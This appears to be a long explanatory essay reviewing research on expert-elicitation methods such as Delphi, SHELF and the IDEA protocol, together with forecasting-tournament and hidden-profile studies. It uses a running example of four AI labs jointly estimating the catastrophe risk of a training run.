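Students probably respond to feedback differently from experts. Someone who has no idea how many telephones Africa had in 1965 loses little by moving to the median, but the rest of the panel is guessing too, so the median may be no better. An expert has more reason to resist a median given without reasons. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, staff from a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions. In a 1983 study by Riggs, Delphi helped students more with a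 football game they knew a lot about than with one they knew little about. These results suggest that experiments on students underestimate Delphi, but also that Delphi could make estimates less accurate on questions nobody knows much about, which may include the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

The discussion groups in these experiments were also artificial. Members of a real committee, unlike strangers in a laboratory, usually care about the result and have some idea whose judgment to trust. More realistic experiments might therefore improve the results for both methods, and nobody can predict which would gain more. Rowe and Wright regard this as conjecture and still recommend Delphi over ordinary meetings.

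### Sending back numbers or reasons

Thin feedback is the easiest of the three weaknesses to fix. Lab D can infer from a median of 0.7% only that it is in a minority. If the facilitator also sent back rationales, Lab D could judge whether the majority had good reasons.

Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons between rounds improved answers and found no benefit. In one experiment, students whose second answers fell outside the first-round quartiles wrote down their reasons, and everyone in their group read a summary before the third round. A control group received no reasons. None of the changes was statistically significant, and Dalkey wrote that the reasons clearly did not produce greater improvement. The questionnaire groups in his earlier comparison with face-to-face discussion also exchanged reasons, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

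Dalkey also acknowledged that none of his experiments fed back hard information, since the students had only their general knowledge to draw on. He thought it unsurprising that "piling opinion on opinion" soon stopped helping, and he left open whether exchanging real evidence would help. A rationale that reveals an unseen test result provides such evidence, unlike one that explains a guess about telephones.

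Later experiments gave more support for sharing reasons. Best (1974) found that judgments could be more accurate when people saw reasons along with averages than when they saw averages alone. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, tested the two kinds of feedback separately. Some participants estimated again without feedback, some saw means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without averages.

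The participants who saw reasons improved the most over the rounds. They were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Participants in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate. Rowe and Wright infer that information persuades people less readily than the wish to fit in with a group, but improves their judgment more. Their 2001 account gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear how much accuracy a facilitator should expect to gain from collecting reasons.

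Feedback has also failed to beat the most basic control, asking people to estimate again without new information. Boje and Murnighan's experiment and the one by Parenté's team both included such groups, and feedback was either superfluous or harmful. This conflicts with Dalkey's finding that people don't improve without feedback. Rowe and Wright blame the poor quality of the feedback, which in most studies consisted only of averages. However, Boje and Murnighan did pass on some written arguments. Rowe and Wright reply that probably no feedback could have worked with that combination of task and participants, which may be true but is hard to check afterwards.

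Rationales can only help if panel members take them seriously. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panel members give too little weight to other people's views, and suggest that more involvement and motivation would reduce this bias. They propose asking for detailed reasoning and making sure that the panel evaluates every opinion properly. This takes time and gets harder as the panel grows. Twelve estimators explaining their risk estimates could produce a lot of reading, and people with too much to read tend to take shortcuts, such as going along with the majority.

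Delphi may make estimates more accurate, or it may only make them more alike. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) took up this question in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*. They built a model of how people forecasting Australian rules football changed their opinions. In the model, the chance that someone will change their opinion depends on the person's characteristics, the situation, the method and the interactions among them. For example, a knowledgeable forecaster with plenty of time might respond to a rationale, while a rushed one might notice only which answer was most popular.

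In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call a change of opinion "virtuous" if it is for the better. They argue that researchers should study what causes such changes instead of running more comparisons of whole methods. In their design, each participant makes a judgment, receives other people's opinions and can then revise the judgment. Because the participants don't have to interact as a real group, the researchers can vary one feature at a time.

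Their first experiment used this design to test how group size and diversity of opinion affect forecasts. People were most likely to change their minds in the smallest and largest groups, but group size had no effect on the amount of virtuous opinion change. On this evidence, a facilitator who sees many revisions after a round of feedback has no reason to think the panel has moved closer to the truth.

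## Facilitated discussion and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi panel, Lab A can read that a test result worries one of its rivals, but it can't ask how the rival ran the test. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue that this lack of direct discussion makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. They cite a plant health exercise that used Delphi to collect probability distributions and had long delays, possibly because the experts couldn't talk to each other or to the facilitator.

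Facilitated discussion lets estimators question one another. The facilitator chairs the discussion and encourages quieter members to speak, but gives no estimate. In some methods, the group then gives a single answer, while in others each member makes a new estimate in private.

### SHELF: one answer from the whole group

The best-known method for reaching a single answer is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF. O'Hagan writes on his *SHELF* page that he and Jeremy Oakley first developed it in 2008. He lists nuclear safety, hurricane risks and drug development among the fields in which he has worked as a facilitator. Gosling's *SHELF* (2018) describes the method as a form of behavioural aggregation guided by a facilitator.

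Before the discussion, the facilitator gathers the relevant evidence into a file that every expert reads. Lab D could add its test result to this file. Each expert then privately gives a probability distribution showing how likely each possible value of the unknown quantity is. For the labs, the quantity might be the number of catastrophes in 10,000 comparable training runs.

O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, covers three ways of obtaining these private distributions. In the quartile method, the expert names a value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, then divides each half the same way. In the tertile method, the expert divides the range into three equally likely parts. In the roulette method, the expert places chips on a grid, putting more on the more likely values.

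The facilitator shows the group all the distributions and asks the experts to explain their differences. After the debate, the group has to agree on one distribution that represents what a rational impartial observer would believe after reading the evidence and listening to the experts. Lab A can therefore accept a distribution that gives meaningful weight to a 3% risk, even if it privately considers 3% far too high. The facilitator asks what probability the observer would give to the true figure being below certain values, fits a curve to the answers and lets the group correct it.

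In a simplified example, the labs might agree on these probabilities for the observer:

| Catastrophes per 10,000 runs | If Lab D's test result leaves the group doubtful | If it convinces most of the group |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 30% | 10% |
| About 40 | 30% | 20% |
| About 100 | 25% | 20% |
| About 300 | 15% | 50% |
| Resulting risk for one run | 0.85% | 1.8% |

The risk for one run is the average of the four rates, weighted by their probabilities. The mean of the four labs' original estimates was 1.1% regardless of the quality of Lab D's evidence. A discussion can give strong evidence more weight than a formula that counts every lab equally does.

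However, nobody outside the room can check how the group arrived at those weights. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues object that consensus is hard to verify or reproduce, and that discussion groups are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. The experts also decide what the imaginary impartial observer would believe, so a bias they all share will affect the answer. If they can't agree at all, later versions of SHELF average their opinions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021).

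The facilitator also seems to matter a lot. SHELF's developers think that an untrained person who follows their documentation carefully can run a competent session. Hanea, Hemming and Nane find it intuitive that experienced facilitators would handle groups better, but they know of no study of how much facilitators influence group dynamics in these protocols.

There is a little direct evidence that SHELF works. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) used expert judgments from the planning of a clinical trial to compare SHELF with an equally weighted average and with the Classical Method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. All three outperformed the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This was a single exercise, so the ranking may depend on the experts and questions used.

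### Meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and markets

Dalkey's small experiments gave weak evidence against face-to-face discussion. Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong (2011) ran a larger experiment and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between four ways of running a group. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and each group answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages.

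Eleven groups held ordinary meetings and talked until they agreed on each answer. Another 11 were nominal groups, whose members estimated alone, discussed the questions and then gave final estimates privately. The researchers took the median of those final estimates. Members of the Delphi groups worked at separate computers and estimated twice, seeing everyone's estimates and comments in between. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts without giving reasons, and the contract prices served as the group's estimates.

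Delphi beat ordinary meetings on only two of the ten questions and matched them on the other eight. The markets never beat the meetings and did worse on three questions. Nominal groups and meetings differed little. None of the eight specialists who had predicted how the methods would rank expected meetings to beat any of the other three. Delphi, nominal groups and markets all improved on the participants' own earlier estimates, but only Delphi was clearly better than a simple average of those estimates.

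The result for nominal groups is discouraging for IDEA, which also places a discussion between two private estimates. But Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, so the students had little to tell one another. The labs would have more to share, such as Lab D's test result. The nominal groups also settled on a group answer before their members made their final private estimates, which IDEA doesn't require. Earlier findings on nominal groups are mixed. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that they were more accurate than both meetings and Delphi, while Fischer found no differences in 1981.

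The students preferred talking in person. They rated meetings and nominal groups as highly cooperative and effective, and liked the markets least. Graefe and Armstrong point out that people who are unhappy with a procedure may reject even an accurate result. A lab that has to delay a training run because of a collective estimate would need some confidence in how the group produced it.

### How IDEA works

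Most elements of IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) are older, but its developers combined them into a fixed procedure, which researchers have since applied to AI risk too:

1. Each estimator researches the question and privately sends a first estimate to the facilitator.
2. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates, usually on a graph without names, along with their average and any written comments.
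3. The estimators discuss their differences in a meeting, by email or on a website. The facilitator asks people with unusually high or low estimates to explain them, and clears up any wording that people have read in different ways.
4. Each estimator makes a second estimate, privately and anonymously, and may keep the first one.
5. The facilitator or an analyst combines the second estimates with a formula, usually the mean.

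Unlike Delphi, IDEA has only one round of revision, and its participants talk to each other directly. They lose some anonymity because they often reveal their estimates when defending them, but nobody sees who changed their mind afterwards. Lab A could spot its misplaced decimal point while explaining its calculation to the others, then correct its estimate without announcing it.

SHELF and IDEA can differ on when to share evidence. SHELF's participants read the common file before they make any judgment. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) used IDEA in an ecological study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, and gave participants past data with some questions. They suspected that participants stayed too close to this data, and they recommend withholding background data until the discussion so that people first use their own judgment. This would keep the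 labs' first estimates more independent, but Labs A, B and C would make theirs without knowing about Lab D's test result.

### Asking for a range before a best estimate

In IDEA's three-step format for the probability of an event, the estimator gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. Lab C might answer 0.2%, 4% and 1%. The range comes first because people who start with a best estimate tend to choose a range too close to it.

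It isn't clear what this range means for a one-off event. The run will either cause a catastrophe or not, and its outcome can't show whether the true probability lay between 0.2% and 4%. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues accept this criticism and say the range is mainly meant to make people think harder about their best estimate. This is plausible, but Hanea, Hemming and Nane call it an intuition that hasn't been tested enough. They recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations.

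Estimates of quantities use a four-step format, which adds a question about how confident the expert is that the true value lies within the range. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues used this format to forecast how many aircraft of a certain type the Australian military would lose. Experts imagined a foreign air force that operated the same number of aircraft and lost a given number of them to a cause such as crew inexperience. They then estimated how many Australia would lose to the same cause.

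Suppose the foreign air force lost ten aircraft. An expert might say that Australia would lose between six and 16, with a best estimate of ten, and be 60% confident in that range. Another expert might be 80% confident in a different range, so the analyst converts both to the same confidence level. To turn a 60% range into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from six to four and the upper end from 16 to 19. The expert sees the new range and can change it in the second round.

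Letting people choose their own confidence level makes them less overconfident than asking them directly for a 90% range. But converting their ranges to 90% is crude and works badly for rare events. If Lab C expects 100 catastrophes in 10,000 runs, with a 60% range of 20 to 400, the converted range is −20 to 550. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues cut off such ranges at zero, which here would suggest that the risk might be zero. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale instead would give about 9 to 800. The labs would need to agree on the scale beforehand, as they would on the pooling formula.

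### Why IDEA doesn't seek consensus

IDEA's developers advise strongly against making a group agree, because its highest-status or most persistent members can then decide the figure. Participants instead make their final estimates alone and can ignore arguments that didn't convince them. Their separate estimates also show any remaining disagreement, which a single agreed figure would hide.

The drawback is that the mean gives a lab that ignored the discussion as much weight as one that learned from it. If Lab D's test result is convincing and Lab A refuses to consider it, Lab A's estimate still makes up a quarter of the mean. SHELF's impartial observer could discount Lab A's estimate, but only if the group agreed. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no experiment comparing the two methods that is large enough to show which of these problems is worse in practice.

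Hemming, Walshe and colleagues note that policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change call for groups of experts to reach consensus in their judgments, but give little or no advice on how to do so.

### The forecasting tournament

IDEA's developers refined it as one of five university-based teams in the US intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Over four years, 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, made both a first and a second forecast on at least one of 155 questions about world events. They worked online in groups of about ten.

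*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compared IDEA with a plain average of forecasts and with a prediction market. The paper reports that IDEA performed well against both, but that some results were not statistically significant and the study may have been too small to detect some important effects. It presents its conclusions as conjectures for later research to test.

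Discussion might also have made the forecasters' errors more alike, which would weaken the benefit of averaging. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* (2016) examined this with geopolitical forecasts and found that the loss of independence was fairly modest and that greater group accuracy made up for it. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues even describe the correlations before and after discussion as effectively the same.

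Even a modest rise in the correlation between labs' errors makes their average less accurate unless the individual estimates improve. If four labs' errors correlate at 0.3 before a discussion and 0.4 after it, then by the error formula for averages, each lab's expected squared error must fall by about 14% to keep the mean as accurate as before. The tournament results suggest that exchanging information can produce a gain of this kind, but the forecasters in those tournaments had no commercial reason to withhold anything.

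Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) compared individual forecasts before and after discussion. Most forecasters who changed their minds moved towards the actual outcome, so their average Brier scores improved. Forecasters also gave narrower ranges after the discussion, although those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

It is much less certain that the discussion caused the improvement. The researchers note that they had no control group that made a second forecast without discussion, so thinking about the question again might have been enough to improve their forecasts. The Delphi experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people improve without feedback. The second forecasts also came later, when more news about the events may have been available.

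The researchers also found that, among people who answered at least 20 questions, those who commented more, shared more material and viewed more of what others shared had better Brier scores. This is consistent with discussion helping, but keen participants probably also did more research of their own, and may have been better forecasters from the start. A fairer test would assign people at random to discuss a question or to reconsider it alone for the same length of time.

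### Forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef

The ecological study by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues shows more clearly how much of the improvement came from averaging. In March 2016, 76 people began estimating 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would later measure on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of days of warm water. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups, which worked by email. Eighteen people dropped out before the second estimate, leaving five to nine in each group, and the researchers had to abandon one question because the data collection changed.

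The table shows the median error for individuals and for groups, where a group's estimate is the mean of its members' estimates. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score on a question is about 0.31.

| | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Groups | 0.032 | 0.027 |

Averaging the first estimates reduced the error by 0.010, and the second round reduced it by a further 0.005, so two-thirds of the gain came without discussion. The groups' first estimates were slightly more accurate than the typical individual's second estimate. Combining all 58 people who stayed to the end was no better than relying on the average group of five to nine, so four labs with two or three estimators each might already have enough people, if those from the same lab didn't share too many errors.

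Some of the individual improvements came from correcting mistakes. One question asked for the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that observers would count in a two-minute tow at Rib Reef, and the answer was 0.14. One participant had estimated 60, apparently confusing the count with a percentage of coral cover, and lowered the figure to 0.6 during the discussion. Another realised that the reef wasn't where they had thought and cut their estimate to 4. In a group of ten, an estimate of 60 adds 6 to the mean. Taking the median would also have protected the group's estimate from this error, but the group wouldn't have learned why the participant's figure was so high.

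Participants changed their best estimates on a median of only three of the 13 questions. The typical participant got closer to the truth on 67% of the questions they revised. The groups' means got closer 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, although six of the eight groups improved slightly overall.

The mean of a group's estimates can become less accurate even when everyone who revises their estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose the true answer is 10 and two people estimate 4 and 16, so their mean is correct. If the second person lowers their estimate to 12, they become more accurate, but the mean falls to 8. Evidence that discussion improves individual estimates therefore supports IDEA less strongly than evidence that it improves the pooled estimate.

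This study also had no control group, and news reached the participants between the two rounds. Reports of coral bleaching spread widely towards the end of the discussion, and estimates on the bleaching question typically rose. But participants said that the graphs of everyone's estimates helped them notice when they had misread a question, and people who merely estimated again might have missed those mistakes.

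### Losses of a military aircraft

The participants in the Australian defence study were more like the labs' risk teams, because they were engineers and other specialists judging a technology new to their organisation. The aircraft, which Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues call the "Skua", had flown elsewhere but not with the Australian forces. Twenty specialists made first estimates by email and second estimates at one of two workshops. They answered 17 questions about future losses, as well as others whose answers the researchers could check. The researchers excluded 11 people from the scoring because they had seen or already knew at least one of those answers, which left nine people and 14 questions.

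The specialists were far too confident. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten, but the typical specialist's ranges did so on only five of the 14 questions (36%). Specialists with more experience or higher self-ratings did not perform better, though the sample was so small that a real link would be hard to detect.

Averaging the nine experts' distributions before any discussion produced ranges that contained the true value on 13 of the 14 questions (93%). The pooled ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's, so part of the improvement came from their greater width. The pooled best estimate was also more accurate than those of all but one expert.

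Discussion mainly improved the individuals' estimates. Eight of the nine people improved, and their ranges typically contained the truth 18 percentage points more often, or on two or three more questions out of 14. Most remained badly overconfident. The pooled ranges still contained the truth 93% of the time, and the pooled best estimates became only slightly more accurate. As in the reef study, most of the benefit for the final answer came from averaging, the step that takes the least effort.

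Even the measured gain for individuals may be overstated. Some workshop participants had seen answers to the test questions. The organisers asked them to keep quiet when those questions came up, but a facial expression or an earlier remark could still have revealed something about the answers. Again, there was no comparison group that estimated twice without discussion.

The workshops had benefits that accuracy scores don't measure. The discussion revealed that one question about future losses had two equally valid meanings, so the researchers split it in two. The experts also identified more than 207 factors that could raise or lower the losses, giving the military a list of risks to investigate. If the labs produced a similar list, they could see which of their disagreements further tests might settle. The facilitators thought people talked more fully in person than in their remote projects,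 but that strong personalities were harder to manage.

Averaging corrected overconfidence in the defence study but not in the reef study, possibly because the researchers averaged the ranges differently. In the reef study, participants' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time, and the groups' ranges did no better before discussion. The reef researchers averaged the lower and upper ends of the ranges separately, which gives a range of average width. The defence researchers averaged whole probability distributions, so the pooled range widened when experts disagreed.

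For example, Lab A might give a 90% range of 5 to 15 catastrophes in 10,000 runs, and Lab D a range of 255 to 445. Averaging the endpoints gives 130 to 230, which overlaps neither lab's range. Averaging the distributions gives a range from just above 5 to just below 445, which at least shows that the labs disagree.

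## How exchanging reasons can improve accuracy

Suppose two labs, X and Y, both initially estimate a 1% chance that a planned training run would end in catastrophe. Each then sees a test result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each lab multiplies its odds by five. Odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99, so both labs report 4.8%, which is also the mean and median of their estimates.

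Whether 4.8% is right depends on where the results came from. If both labs read the same report from an outside tester, they share one piece of evidence, and 4.8% is correct. If they ran separate tests whose results are independent given the truth, someone who already knew whether the danger was real could not use one result to better predict the other. Anyone who saw both results should then multiply the odds by five twice, which gives 25 to 99, or 20.2%. Tests that share some flaws fall in between. For example, if Y's result, given X's, is only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the answer is 7.0%.

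The range widens with more labs. Four labs that each report 4.8% could together hold evidence that justifies anything from 4.8% to 86%. Reassuring evidence adds up in the same way. Two labs whose results are each five times more likely if the run is safe would both report 0.2%, but their combined evidence might justify 0.04%.

The clerk receives the same numbers in every case, so applying a formula to them cannot distinguish the cases. Doubling the log-odds, which worked well on tournament forecasts, would wrongly lower 4.8% to 0.25%, since the evidence raised both labs' estimates from 1%.

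X and Y could settle the matter by naming the tests they relied on, but a facilitator might never ask them to. In classical Delphi and IDEA, the facilitator mainly asks outliers for their reasons, and X and Y gave identical estimates. To catch cases like this, the facilitator has to ask every lab for its evidence, even when the estimates match. The most useful rationale would give the lab's starting probability, the test it relied on, and how much more likely the test result would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

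### Four kinds of gain

The labs' combined evidence can justify an estimate above or below all of their initial ones, which averaging cannot produce. Exchanging reasons can also improve an estimate in three other ways, even when all the labs have the same evidence.

Exchanging reasons can give the labs a shared understanding of the question. Suppose that, in the example with four labs, Lab D's 3% covers any accident that kills more than a hundred people, while the other labs have in mind a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. If D would give 0.5% for a disaster of that size, the mean falls from 1.1% to 0.5% and the median from 0.7% to 0.45%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the training run.

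Discussion also corrects errors, such as the reef forecaster's 60 starfish or Lab A's misplaced decimal point. A rival that uses a different method may be more likely to notice such a mistake than a colleague who uses the same method.

Finally, estimators can recognise who knows more. If Lab D spent three months on its test and Lab A only read a two-page summary of a different test, both can see that D's estimate deserves more weight, even though neither lab has a track record. This gain is the least secure of the four, because self-ratings were a poor guide in Dalkey's experiments and a group can mistake confidence for knowledge.

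Experiments can show whether people who exchange reasons become more accurate than people who don't, but they rarely separate these gains, because one good explanation can produce several of them.

### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

Unlike the IDEA studies, the Good Judgment Project had a comparison group that worked without discussion. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different ways of working (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

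In the first year, some people worked alone, and others worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts. A third group joined online teams of up to 25, whose members could share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. In the second year, the researchers dropped the group that worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and limited ordinary teams to 15 members. The two years covered 199 questions about world events.

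The table gives average Brier scores for forecasters without training in probability on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are half the published values so that they fit the 0-to-1 scale.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' numbers | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
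| Year 2, alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

Team members beat people working alone in every period, by 0.010 to 0.050. The larger differences are about the same as the 0.05 gain from averaging the forecasts of people working alone in the same tournament. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which could distort these raw averages, so Mellers and colleagues also compared scores within each question. Teams still did clearly better, and their advantage also remained after the researchers adjusted for how early people made their forecasts and how often they updated them.

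However, the researchers also taught the teams to insist on good evidence, explain their forecasts, give constructive criticism and work together effectively. Team members could also see how their team ranked against others. The trial therefore shows the combined effect of training, rankings and the exchange of reasons, so four labs that only swapped documents might gain less.

Among people without probability training, seeing only other people's numerical forecasts improved the last-week score by just 0.005, and working in a team improved it by a further 0.040. Among people who had taken a 45-minute course in probability, seeing the numbers improved the score by 0.030 and teamwork by another 0.020. Trained forecasters apparently got more from the numbers alone, which left less for discussion to add.

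As in IDEA's groups, people who commented more were more accurate, but again the commenting may not have caused the accuracy. The correlation was only about 0.2 in each year, so commenting accounted for at most about 4% or 5% of the differences in accuracy.

In both years, teamwork made forecasters better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, but Mellers and colleagues report that it improved calibration only in the second. Calibration matters more to the labs, since a lab that says 0.1% when it should say 1% has made a serious mistake even if it ranks the risks of different runs correctly.

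Teams can do worse when something unlikely happens. In September 2011 the project asked forecasters whether government forces would be involved in a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. Its best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, equivalent to forecasting 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 0.655, equivalent to forecasting 19% throughout. One question isn't enough to show that teams underestimate rare events, but the tournament's averages can't rule it out, because most of its questions were not about rare disasters.

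The project's best-known result is weaker evidence for the value of discussion than it seems. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 top performers from the first year into five elite teams, whose last-week score was 0.035. These "superforecasters" had already proved their skill, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The researchers did not assign equally skilled and motivated people to work alone, so they could not separate the effect of discussion from the effects of skill and effort.

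These scores also all measure individuals' forecasts, so they don't show how much discussion improved the pooled forecast, which is the figure the labs would use.

### Many small debates

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether discussion makes pooled answers more accurate. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

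The analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Individuals' errors fell by 31% after the discussion. On the four questions that the groups had not discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%, so thinking again explains little of the improvement.

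One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten people's first answers. Group answers were more accurate only when the researchers averaged at least three of them.

The error formula for averages can reproduce this pattern with invented numbers. Suppose that individuals' answers have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, and that their errors are otherwise independent. The average of five people's answers then has an expected squared error of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. For 1,400 people, the error is 1.003, almost all of it from bias. Now suppose that discussion reduces the squared bias to 0.36 and that group answers have a variance of 1.44. One group's answer has an error of 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8, the same as the average of five separate people. The average of four groups'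 answers has an error of 0.36 + 1.44/4 = 0.72, compared with 1.003 for the whole crowd.

The measurements fit this explanation. Navajas and colleagues found that group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first answers. After discussion, answers varied less within groups but more between them. Averaging across groups could therefore cancel errors that members of a group had come to share. Averaging second answers from people in different groups produced 26% less error, on average, than averaging the same number from people who had talked to each other.

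The four labs could copy this arrangement if each supplied three estimators. They could form three panels with one person from each lab, keep the panels apart until all have finished, and then average the results. An argument that misled one panel wouldn't automatically mislead the others.

The experiment also gives some support to asking for private estimates after a discussion, as IDEA does. Averages of individuals' revised answers were more accurate overall than averages of the groups' agreed answers, although this depended on the question. The comparison with IDEA isn't exact, because participants had agreed on a group answer before they revised their own.

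The team then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups. The average of four of their group answers again beat the average of the 5,180 people's first answers. Afterwards, the students rated how much various procedures had helped them agree. They gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, and averaging their estimates between 3.5 and 5, depending on the question. People don't always know how they reached a decision, but the data from the large crowd support these ratings. None of seven simple rules, which included taking the median and following the most confident person, matched the accuracy of the groups' actual answers.

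Almost everyone has seen a picture of the Eiffel Tower, and people discussing it for a minute can find useful comparisons with other buildings. They have fewer such comparisons for the risk of an unprecedented training run. Navajas and colleagues also limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions where nobody has a strategic reason to favour an answer.

### When the decisive fact belongs to one person

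Pooling evidence should help most when each member knows something important that the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups share such facts and found that they did so poorly. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while Candidates B and C had four of each. The remaining facts about all three were neutral.

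In some groups, every member received all the facts. In other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good points, a different two for each person. The researchers also hid some of the rivals' faults from most members. One version made B look best to everybody, and another made B look best to half the group and C to the other half. Together, the four members always had all the facts, and the researchers warned them that the others might know things they didn't. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see which option is best until the group combines its information.

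| What members read beforehand | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial facts that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial facts that favoured B for two members and C for two | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Across the last two rows, only 18% of the groups with split information chose A. Discussion slightly reduced support for A, though a full exchange of facts should have raised it. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, even though most members had already read those points.

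Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases in what people mention. First, a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact he or she knows, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Second, people tend to recall and present facts that favour the option they already prefer.

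Suppose that four labs each start with a 1% estimate that a run is dangerous. All have read an outside evaluation whose result is five times as likely if the run is safe. Each lab also has a worrying result of its own that is three times as likely if the run is dangerous. The results are all independent given whether the run is safe or dangerous. Each lab reports 0.6%, lower than its starting estimate, but all five results together support 14%. If the labs spend their meeting on the evaluation that everyone has read, they will stay at 0.6% and feel reassured by their agreement.

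Later research confirmed the general pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when every member had all of it.

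*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups. Team performance correlated at 0.50 with sharing information that only one member held, and at 0.32 with talking openly in general. But groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew. This tendency was stronger on tasks without a demonstrably correct answer, although only four studies measured it on such tasks. The labs would face this kind of task, since nobody in the room could prove an estimate of catastrophic risk right.

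The meta-analysis also found that groups shared more when their members resembled one another and when more of them could have found the answer alone, so the groups that had the most to gain from sharing did the least of it. Similarly, the labs' different tests and methods make a joint estimate worthwhile but may also make a useful exchange harder.

Hidden-profile experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because researchers choose the facts so that the ones everyone knows point to the wrong answer. Nobody knows how often that happens outside a laboratory. In most of the experiments, groups also choose between options, so a fact that doesn't change their choice has no effect on the result, whereas any fact can shift a probability estimate a little. The studies show that groups often fail to mention important evidence, but they don't measure how far this would move a panel's probability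 from the right one.

### Which remedies work

Groups can miss the right answer even when they are paid to find it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes told participants exactly how much each characteristic of a candidate was worth and rewarded them for choosing the best one. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. The researchers' analysis suggests that memory is part of the cause, since people can share only the facts they remember. Larger groups don't reliably do better. According to the paper on heart rates, they tend to talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

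More discussion helps only if it brings out facts that some members didn't know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about facts that all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that a formal advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more of both shared and unshared information than they did in unstructured discussion. A procedure that increases both may therefore waste much of the extra discussion time.

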